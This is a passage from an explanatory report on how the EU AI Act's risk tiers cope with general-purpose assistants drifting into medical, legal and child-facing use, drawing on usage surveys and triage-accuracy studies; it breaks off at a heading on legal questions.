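# When general-purpose AI models move into higher-stakes uses than they were assessed for

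## What is a tiered safety threshold, and what is use drift?

A tiered safety threshold is a safety requirement whose strictness depends on the use that a product's maker declares for it. The best-known example in artificial intelligence is the European Union's general law on AI, the 2024 AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026. The company behind an AI system states what the system is for, the law assigns that use to a tier, and the company tests the system against that tier's requirements. This suits software that does one job, such as ranking job applicants, better than it suits general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and were not built for one declared use. People use these models through assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and can ask for a soup recipe and a minute later ask about a pain in the chest.

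Use drift is a change in what people use a system for, or in who uses it, after its safety assessment. It can happen without any change to the model.

### From a declared use to a test

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. The next level covers high-risk uses, which can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's examples include exam scoring, CV sorting and robot-assisted surgery. The Act sets transparency requirements for limited-risk systems and leaves minimal-risk systems unregulated. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing (2025) explains in its October 2026 update that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, but general-purpose models by their capabilities.

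A system's place on this ladder depends largely on what its provider declares. The provider is the company, person or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, defines the intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital or a school. Someone who asks an assistant about their own rash is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment kept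 this exemption. Members of the public who bring medical or legal questions to an assistant therefore have no deployer's duties under the Act, and the only declaration on record is the provider's.

Under *Article 6*, a declared use can become high-risk in two ways. The system may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU product law. Or its use may be listed in *Annex III*, which includes emergency triage, recruitment, credit scoring, the evaluation of students' learning and help for judges in interpreting the law. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before launch. *Annex III* does not list general medical or legal advice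 to the public, or chat products for children. A chatbot that its maker sells as a medical device can still be high-risk under the product test.

The draft examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page show how much a system's classification depends on the declaration. A chatbot is high-risk if an official deciding on a person's care benefits uses it to answer legal questions about that person's eligibility. If it only supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, it falls under the exception for narrow tasks. A chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service is also high-risk, but an AI system that helps a customer understand a loan application form is not, as long as it plays no part in the credit decision. A single general-purpose model could plausibly run all four systems.

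*Article 9* then requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are set in advance and suit the intended purpose. *Article 15* adds that the system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider declares in the instructions for use. Neither article contains a number. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to supply the detail, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, the one harmonised standard they had published by October 2026 concerns quality management. The high-risk rules have also been postponed by an amending law, which National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act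 therefore clearly illustrates how a tiered threshold is supposed to work, but as of December 2026 it offers no official figure for how often a high-risk system may go wrong.

The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A parent who asks an assistant about a child's fever can commit misuse in this sense without doing anything blameworthy, if the provider's documents consistently rule out medical advice. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of such misuse and to consider whether the system is likely to affect under-18s badly. But it applies only to systems already in the high-risk tier. A system's intended purpose determines whether it belongs there, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification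 of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat misuse as outside that purpose by definition. The draft, which is not binding, counts high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. If the provider clearly excludes a use in all its materials, the system may stay in its original tier even if everyone knows that people use it that way.

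Providers' documentation does little to close this gap. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue that assessments of the most capable general-purpose systems must look beyond intended uses. They also find that companies document intended uses and limitations unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list foreseeable misuses. Better documentation would help only partly, because developers may not anticipate every application of a model, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. It concludes that evaluation has to follow the actual deployment rather than rely on the model's general description.

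### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Several different things can happen to a system after its assessment, and discussions of "drift" often run them together.

People may bring new tasks to an AI tool. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant inside a clinical research platform that is meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation, but a user might ask it for a diagnosis or a choice of treatment. A trade-press article, *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, gives a hypothetical office example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot, but an employee screens CVs with it anyway. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists recruitment as high-risk, so this use of Copilot is high-risk, and under Article 25 the employer may have taken on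 a provider's duties.

Use can also drift when the tasks stay the same but different people start using the model. If a provider tests an assistant with adults and it then becomes popular with twelve-year-olds, the questions about homework, diets and quarrels with friends may look much the same, but how readily users act on a bad answer, and how much harm follows, may well differ.

In other cases, another firm builds the model into its own product. The AI Act calls such a firm a downstream provider. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that a model rated low-risk in isolation can produce high-risk outcomes once it feeds a larger decision process. In these cases there is at least a new company that can declare a new intended purpose, but the model's original developer may have tested it for a quite different use.

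Finally, the provider may update the model. Zhou notes that this can change a product's behaviour even when nobody has touched the product's own code. The changes can be large and hard to detect. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a paper on customers moving between versions of commercial models, cites earlier work in which 21–28% of test items showed a reliable change. Running the test only once missed 42% of the items that had changed.

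New tasks, new users and new products are all forms of use drift, whereas an update is a model change. A provider that suspects a model change can repeat its old tests, enough times to average out the randomness in the answers, and compare the results. Repeating the tests doesn't help with use drift, because the same model gets the same score on the same questions, and the provider learns nothing about the new questions people are asking. The two also occur together. A more capable model probably attracts harder questions, and new tools can change what an assistant can do for its existing users.

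Engineers have older terms for similar changes. Zhou distinguishes data drift, in which a system's inputs change over time, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and desired outputs changes. Use drift is mostly data drift, but a new group of users can also cause concept drift, since a good answer for an adult may be a poor one for a child who asks in the same words.

*Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, a commentary on EU device law and large language models (the technology behind assistants), argues that use drift is not new. Clinicians and patients already use medicines and devices off-label, for purposes the regulator did not approve, and regulators have experience of dealing with it. The comparison seems right for a specialised medical model, which has a narrow label, but it is weaker for a general assistant, whose label may be so broad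 that nobody can tell where off-label use begins.

### Why an average can hide drift

The effect of a change in use on harm can be written as a formula:

*expected harm = number of conversations × the sum over uses of (share × serious-error rate × severity)*

The share is the fraction of conversations that belong to a given use, such as medical questions. The serious-error rate is the fraction of those conversations in which the assistant makes a serious mistake. Severity measures how bad such a mistake is on average. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and the formula adds the volume of use and the mix of uses. Use drift mainly changes the shares, but a new group of users can also alter the severity or the error rate within a use.

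The figures in this example are invented. An assistant has 10 million conversations a week and makes serious errors in 0.5% of general conversations and 0.4% of medical ones. The general tier allows a serious-error rate of 1%, and the medical tier allows 0.1%. The provider declared general use only, so it tested the assistant against the 1% threshold, and the assistant passed. Medical conversations later rise from 1% to 6% of the total.

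| Invented example, per week | Medical share 1% | Medical share 6% |
|---|---|---|
| General conversations | 9,900,000 | 9,400,000 |
| Medical conversations | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Serious general errors (0.5%) | 49,500 | 47,000 |
| Serious medical errors (0.4%) | 400 | 2,400 |
| All serious errors | 49,900 | 49,400 |
| Overall serious-error rate | 0.499% | 0.494% |

Serious medical errors have increased sixfold, yet the overall error rate has fallen slightly. The assistant is a little more accurate on medical questions than on general ones, so each conversation that moves from general to medical use lowers the average. A provider that watched only the average would conclude that the product was getting safer, however far the drift went. If every conversation became medical, the overall error rate would fall to 0.4%, well within the general tier's 1% threshold, but there would be 40,000 serious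 medical errors a week.

Whether the change is worse overall depends on how severe the errors are. The drift adds 2,000 medical errors and removes 2,500 general ones, so expected harm rises if a serious medical error is more than 1.25 times as bad as a serious general one (2,500 divided by 2,000). If it is 20 times as bad, which is also an invented figure, expected harm rises about 65%, from 57,500 units a week to 95,000.

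The medical error rate was four times the medical tier's limit from the beginning, when medical questions were only 1% of the total. Drift made this existing failure, which the provider had no obligation to look for, six times as large.

The same averaging problem has appeared in real evaluations. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) examined how well language models predict what users will do after a dialogue with an AI agent. Gains on statements that users later fulfilled offset losses on those they did not, so the overall result looked reassuring. A different mix of cases could have changed that result even if performance within each group had stayed the same. The paper recommends reporting accuracy separately for each group. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) makes a similar case for model rankings, arguing that overall averages obscure differences between domains, groups of people and users' intentions.

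Separate reporting would have revealed the problem in the invented example, since 0.4% is above 0.1%, but not its growth. The medical error rate is 0.4% in both columns, so only the share, or a count of errors, shows that six times as many people are now affected. The example also assumes that error rates stay the same as the share grows. That is doubtful, because people who come to depend on an assistant for medical advice may well ask harder questions than those who tried it once out of curiosity.

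How would anyone notice the medical share rising from 1% to 6% when people do not label their conversations by use? Who must retest the system if the provider never declared a medical use and the person asking has no legal duties? Since the model processes every conversation, could it recognise medical questions and become more careful on its own?

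## How much are general assistants used for health, law and by children?

OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare. Its usage reports give no comparable figure for legal questions, and the regular statistics exclude users who give their age as under 18. The evidence is therefore much better for health than for law or children. Even for health, estimates of its share of use range from about 5% to 21%, depending on what researchers count.

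### Health questions in the conversation data

The 40 million figure comes from *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, which OpenAI released in January 2026. According to the report, more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare, and one in four of the more than 800 million weekly users sends a message about healthcare in a given week. These figures are global, and Axios corrected its article *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* to say that the 40 million are not just Americans.

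Very many people appear to use assistants for health occasionally. A quarter of 800 million is 200 million people a week, while 40 million a day adds up to 280 million over seven days, counting people once for each day they ask. The average health user therefore asks on about 1.4 days a week, although all of these inputs are round numbers or lower bounds.

OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside normal clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. It treats this as a sign that people turn to ChatGPT when they cannot reach a doctor. But a clinic with those hours is closed 73% of the week if it opens Monday to Friday, and 62.5% if it opens every day. People ask few questions while asleep, so seven in ten may be somewhat more than chance would produce. Without the same figure for conversations about other subjects, though, it is weak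 evidence that people use ChatGPT because clinics are closed.

OpenAI does not explain in the report how it decided which messages were about healthcare. The category is broad and includes 1.6 to 1.9 million US messages a week about health insurance, where a mistake may cost money but is less likely to injure anyone. OpenAI also had an interest in showing high demand, because in the same document it asks the US Food and Drug Administration for a clearer route to market for consumer medical AI.

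The best independent check comes from chat histories donated by users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, dating from December 2022 to February 2026. They used software to group the conversations by topic, then a language model to sort the health ones by what the user wanted. Health accounted for 7.7% of conversations overall, with 7.1% in India, 6.7% in Nigeria, 11.6% in Brazil and 5.4% in Pakistan.

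That is higher than OpenAI's figure, but the two are hard to compare. OpenAI counted messages, and the number of messages in a conversation varies widely. The donated conversations also include fitness coaching and emotional wellbeing. The participants were paid volunteers from an online piecework website, and two-thirds of them were men, so the percentages do not describe the four countries as a whole.

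Questions about symptoms or the care of a condition made up roughly a third of these health conversations, or about 2–4% of everything the participants used ChatGPT for. This narrower share is probably the one that matters most for a medical safety threshold. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a privacy study, used a wider definition and found personal health information in about 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. Most of that was low-risk material such as lifestyle tracking, which alone accounted for 14% of all conversations. Acute symptoms appeared in 16% of the health disclosures, or 3.4% of all conversations. The two studies' categories do not match exactly, but their figures for symptoms are much closer than their figures for health overall.

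Microsoft has published data on Copilot. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. The sample included only health conversations, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of Copilot use concerns health. Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah say in *Health Check* that health was the most common subject on mobile phones in Microsoft's 2025 usage report.

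### Health questions in surveys

Surveys count people instead of messages, and they cover all assistants at once. In June 2026 Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked adults about eight health-related reasons for using chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 25% of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Other polls come from KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation; West Health and Gallup, reported by AP (2026); and Rock Health, a digital health investor, reported in eMarketer's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles*.

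| Survey of US adults | Date | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health–Gallup, from AP | Late 2025 | Not given | Used AI for health in the past 30 days | About 25% |
| KFF | May 2026 | 2,480 | Use AI for health at least monthly | 29% |
| KFF | March 2026 | Not given | Used AI for health in the past year | 32% |
| Rock Health, from eMarketer | December 2025 | About 8,000 | Have used a chatbot for health information | 32% |
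| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

These five results are consistent with each other. All fall between a quarter and roughly a third of adults, and the share is higher when the survey asks about a longer period. OpenAI reported in January that three in five US adults had used AI for health in the previous three months, but according to Axios it surveyed ChatGPT users, which would explain why its figure is nearly twice as high as the others.

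Many people who use AI for health advice do not follow up with a professional. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice said they followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice followed up with a mental health professional. Some of the rest presumably had questions too minor to need a professional, but for others the assistant's answer may have been the only advice they got.

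### Has the share risen, or only the total?

According to KFF, the proportion of US adults who use AI for health at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. This could mean that chatbot users have become more likely to ask about health, or that more people use chatbots.

Pew Research Center (2026) provides figures for chatbot use of any kind: 33% of US adults in August 2024 and 51% in June 2026. Dividing KFF's numbers by Pew's gives a rough estimate of how many chatbot users ask about health every month:

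*2024: 17 ÷ 33 ≈ 52%*

*2026: 29 ÷ 51 ≈ 57%*

On this estimate the proportion has risen only slightly, and the increase may not be real. KFF and Pew surveyed different people in different months, and the difference would disappear if KFF's 2024 figure had been 19% instead of 17%. Pew also changed its question. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which includes those who tried one and gave up, whereas in 2026 it asked whether they ever use one. With the newer wording, the 2024 figure would probably have been lower than 33%. If it had been 30%, the proportion would be 57% in both years.

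Most, and perhaps all, of the growth among US adults therefore seems to come from new chatbot users. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* supports this, reporting the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. However, such surveys cannot show whether each person now asks more health questions, or more serious ones.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026, but OpenAI's published chart has no health category. It uses broad topics such as writing, technical help, practical guidance and seeking information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a companion paper on the donated histories, note that "seeking information" can cover symptoms, celebrity trivia and legal clarifications. The share of medical questions could therefore double without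 visibly changing the size of that category. OpenAI's reports on the data from February, May, June and August 2026 do not give a health share either, so the January figure of "more than 5%" cannot be compared with an earlier or later value on the same definition.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same title as the companion paper, found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of use. The researchers classified 1.58 million messages that adults sent from personal accounts between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study. The growth is an indirect clue that people may be asking more health questions, but more questions about recipes and holiday plans would produce the same result.

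The number of people who ask ChatGPT about healthcare each week has almost certainly risen. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports more than 1 billion ChatGPT users. If one in four still asks about healthcare each week, that is 250 million people, up from 200 million, assuming that OpenAI means weekly users in both cases. The share could fall even as the total grows, because other uses may take up a larger share of messages. Making and analysing images and other media, for example, reached 7.8% of messages in 2026.

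OpenAI reports that people over 35 sent a larger share of ChatGPT messages than a year earlier in almost every country. In the donated histories from Brazil, symptom questions made up 14.9% of health conversations among 18-to-25-year-olds and 21.6% among those aged 36 and over. ChatGPT may therefore receive more medical questions as the share of older users grows, even if no individual user changes their habits.

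### Users began it, and providers followed

People were regularly asking general-purpose ChatGPT about health before OpenAI launched a dedicated section, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. KFF found in June 2024 that one in six adults used AI for health every month, and Rock Health's figure doubled in the year before the launch.

Individual users also seem to widen their use over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. After six months, users sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up, and had doubled the number of task categories they had tried, out of 53. That count is cumulative, so it can't fall, and it includes tasks that users tried once and never returned to. It still shows that what people do in their first month is a poor guide to what they will have tried by their sixth.

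OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing work tasks on consumer plans. Some of the users are presumably doctors, nurses or clinic staff using personal accounts for professional records. The statistics exclude business accounts, including those of clinics that bought ChatGPT for this purpose, so they understate professional use by an unknown amount.

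Providers' own moves into health are easier to identify because they are announced. OpenAI's privacy policy for "Health in ChatGPT" describes a service that takes in medical records from connected accounts and can send updates when new records arrive, so the system can comment on users' health without being asked a question. Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March 2026, shortly after its study of the 500,000 conversations. According to TechTarget, Microsoft argued in the study that patients were turning to chatbots where the health system could not meet their demands. Evidence of undeclared health use thus became part of the case for a product openly offered for health. Whether these launches also change the products' intended purpose in law is a separate question.

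The roles of users and providers are harder to separate than the launch dates suggest. OpenAI was already adjusting its general models for health before it launched its health product. According to Axios, the company says its GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions and direct users to a professional. An assistant that handles medical questions better will probably attract more of them. Surveys since January also combine the use of general assistants with the use of health products, because KFF and Pew ask about AI tools or chatbots in general. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to publish how many health conversations take place inside and outside its health product.

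### Legal questions

OpenAI's usage reports give no legal equivalent of the 5% figure. They sort usage into broad topics, so a question about an eviction notice would probably count as seeking information, and a request to draft a reply to the landlord as writing. Law firms and companies are also likely to use business accounts, which the statistics leave out.

The closest available count is the 1.6 to 1.9 million weekly US messages about health insurance, some of which concern disputes. OpenAI's January report describes Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease whose insurer refused to pay for a treatment his clinician had recommended. He asked ChatGPT to find studies and case reports, used the literature review it produced in his appeal, and won approval through arbitration. OpenAI classifies this as healthcare, but a false citation could have damaged his legal case as well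 as his treatment. A classifier that gives each conversation a single label would miss one of those risks. Because OpenAI selected this success story, it does not show how often such appeals go wrong.

Better message statistics would still not show how many people without a lawyer rely on assistants in court. A provider can see that someone asked for a draft claim, but usually not whether they filed it or showed it to a lawyer first. A court sees the filing but does not know how the person wrote it unless it asks. Surveying people who represent themselves, or requiring them to disclose their use of AI, would give a better estimate than any count of conversations.

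### Children

OpenAI (2026) says in its February report on Signals that it excludes users who declare an age under 18 and people who have opted out of having their data used for training. The 2025 study also covered only adults. But ages are self-reported, so a 13-year-old who enters a false date of birth is counted as an adult. The published figures may therefore include many children, and there is no way to tell how many or what they ask about.

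The independent sources do not cover children either. The youngest group in the donated histories is 18 to 25, and the KFF and Pew health polls sampled adults. Researchers have to ask children and their parents to find out how many children use general assistants, from what age and for what purposes. A survey can reach children who lied to the provider about their age, but it relies on what they remember and are willing to admit.

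About one in ten messages in the 2025 sample asked for tutoring or teaching, and the share rose and fell with the school year. Either university students or schoolchildren who gave false ages would produce that pattern, so the adult data can't show whether children were among the users.

Children can also be affected by an assistant they never use. In the donated histories, women asked on behalf of a dependent in about 11% of their health conversations in Nigeria, 9% in Pakistan, 6% in Brazil and 3% in India. The figure for men was between 1% and 4%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that Costa-Gomes and colleagues' Copilot study found that about one health conversation in seven concerned someone the user cares for. Some of these dependents are elderly parents, but many are presumably children. An age check would not detect these children, because the person typing is an adult.

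## Does a safety assessment for general use hold in medical, legal and child-facing use?

A good result on one test is weak evidence of safety in another use, even when both uses are medical. General assistants now answer written medical questions at least as well as doctors. They do worse, and less predictably, when the task is to judge how urgent a problem is from an incomplete account of it. There is less evidence on legal and child-facing use, and most of it concerns older models, but it shows similar gaps in performance.

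### From exam questions to patients

*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenEvidence, a company that makes AI tools for doctors, achieved the first perfect score on MedQA, a benchmark of exam-style medical questions. *PhysicianBench* (2026) instead tests models on a doctor's work inside realistic patient-record systems. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in all three attempts on only 28% of the tasks, and the next best did so on 18%. The two results come from different models, and three successes out of three is a strict standard, but a perfect exam score evidently leaves a lot of clinical work untested.

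Neither test involves a patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in 2026 by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, describes the best-known experiment with members of the public. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten, ranging from minor illness to a bleed around the brain. Each person had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use, which for many was a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

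| Bean and colleagues | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better on either measure than people without one. The transcripts contain several reasons. Users often left out important symptoms, and they did not always include the right condition in their answers even when a model had mentioned it. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. When two people described the same brain bleed in similar terms, the model told one to rest in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

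In the table, the models alone were nearly perfect at naming the condition, but success fell by at least 60 percentage points once a person was involved. The models failed to choose the right course of action in 43.7% of cases even when working alone, and involving a person lowered success by about another 12 points. A better model could therefore fix much of the failure to choose the right action without doing much about the failure to name the condition.

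All three models date from 2024, so the exact percentages are out of date. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain may describe it more fully or less coherently. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with simulated patients. The finding most likely to last is that neither these simulations nor standard medical benchmarks predicted how real people would fare.

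### Sorting emergencies from minor complaints

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) independently tested ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms only and one with added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each version 16 times, for 960 responses in total, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms down. Three doctors had set the correct answer for each case on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

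ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of seeking emergency care in 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases (52%). Doctors call this under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient needs. In minor cases, 65% of responses recommended more care than necessary, though none sent the patient to an emergency department.

The headline 52% figure covers only two illnesses. There were 28 errors in 32 responses about asthma attacks, and five in 32 responses about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Including those responses would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure is the rate for emergencies in general, because the result depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers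 chose.

Reassurance from relatives had a modest effect. In borderline cases, where doctors considered two neighbouring levels of urgency acceptable, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses (40) when someone had played the symptoms down, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Only 21 of those 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all of the 40 stayed within the acceptable range.

A more worrying result is that ChatGPT Health was inconsistent in showing a banner that links to a crisis line when patients had suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought about a specific method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results, which do not make a suicidal person safer. Across 14 versions of such cases, the banner appeared for only four.

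OpenAI responded that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but this statement of intended purpose does not make the advice any better. iatroX's *ChatGPT Health Under-Triaged 52% of Emergencies* also reports OpenAI's objection that the study did not reflect typical use, in which people exchange several messages with the assistant. That objection has some experimental support.

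In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) put the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The original test had required the assistant to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed the wording and the answer format but kept the medical facts the same, and a second doctor checked the rewritten messages. The results for the two emergency illnesses were as follows.

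| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 20.8% |

Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage advised the patient to see someone soon, usually the same day. A typical answer to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case told the patient to check their glucose and ketones straight away, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The language models scoring the answers had instructions to ignore such conditions, so they recorded this one as the 24–48 hour option. About 60% of all free-text answers made the advice conditional in this way, and 37% asked the patient a question, which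 the patient could answer in a real conversation.

This explains much of the headline rate, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reached the models through a programming interface and did not test the product itself. The models also gave a separate answer in each format, so some of the difference may come from changes in the advice as well as from how the judges scored it. The answer format cannot explain the missing crisis banners, because it was the same for messages with and without blood results.

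The correct answers are also open to dispute. The doctor who audited a sample of 23 responses rated 20 as safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. If doctors disagree about that, a threshold for "serious errors" depends partly on whose judgement the testers use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test with scripted patient replies, so that models can ask questions before anyone scores their advice.

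### Higher stakes, other languages

Even within one specialty, an overall score can hide how a model performs on high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of patients' questions about breathing problems, collected 150 responses from each of three models. The table separates each model's 50 high-risk responses from its other 100.

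| Under-triage | All responses | High-risk | Other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 9% |

Each model under-triages high-risk cases at around two and a half times the rate of other cases. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because an emergency can be wrongly placed at any lower level, while a case that belongs at the lowest level cannot be under-triaged.

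A model's stated confidence does not help users spot these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 in which they under-triaged a psychiatric emergency. The researchers included all the facts needed for the right decision in every message, so omissions like those in the Oxford study did not cause these errors.

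Safety can also fail to carry over when only the language changes. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models twelve questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Five were small models that can run offline, and one was a leading commercial model. Two Hausa speakers graded the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

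The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the commercial model fell only from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa. The two small models with extra medical training did no better in Hausa than the general ones, and often did worse. One of these medical models returned nothing for most Hausa questions, and a general model sometimes answered in Swahili.

The fall among the small models is too large to dismiss, but the reassuring result for the commercial model rests on only eight responses. The other five models each answered twelve questions in two languages, which accounts for 120 of the study's 128 responses. The graders were not clinicians, and they often disagreed about what counted as harmful. The small models gave harmful answers to 25% or 38% of the Hausa questions, depending on how the researchers resolved those disagreements. Testing the models only in English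 would not have revealed either rate.

### Why the same model can help in a clinic

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study conducted with OpenAI, covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. An AI assistant checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. In a sample of visits that independent doctors reviewed, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. How patients felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups.

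The Nairobi assistant ran on GPT-4o, one of the models that failed to help the Oxford participants. The studies differ in many ways, but the main one is probably who used the model. In Nairobi, a trained clinician questioned the patient, recorded the relevant facts and decided whether a warning made sense. In the Oxford study, untrained users had to do all of that themselves. An approval based on the Nairobi results would therefore be a poor guide to how safe the same model is for a patient at home.

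OpenAI has tried to make its benchmarks more realistic. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, scored against criteria that 262 doctors helped write. HealthBench Professional covers 525 tasks that clinicians might bring to an assistant. In a summary reproduced by Wizwand, OpenAI reports that ChatGPT for Clinicians outscored doctors who had unlimited time and web access. That result is more impressive because OpenAI deliberately chose examples that were difficult for its own models. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional* lists scores of 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 for the underlying GPT-5.4. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 66, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*.

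A score of 66 means that a model's answers earned 66% of the available points, not that 66% of the answers were safe. A lost point might mean an omitted detail or a missed heart attack. A regulator that wanted to enforce a medical tier would still need to know the rate of serious errors.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison of answers to the public's health questions, based on 3,500 reviewed responses. Doctors rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the model available to free users, above answers written by other doctors. They also found fewer missed warning signs and fewer failures to ask for necessary context in the model's answers. This is strong evidence about the quality of the written answers, although it comes from the company that makes the product and does not show what patients understood or did next.

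OpenAI also reports that the rate of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI's monitors flag only possible problems, though The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* describes this as a fall in incorrect health statements. OpenAI does not give the starting rate. At a hypothetical starting rate of one in 1,000, a 71% fall would still leave 290,000 flagged responses per billion health responses.

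OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports further improvement, with every GPT-5.6 model beating GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers medical and child-facing use separately from its general safety tests, with sections on HealthBench, mental health and users under 18.

### Legal questions and invented cases

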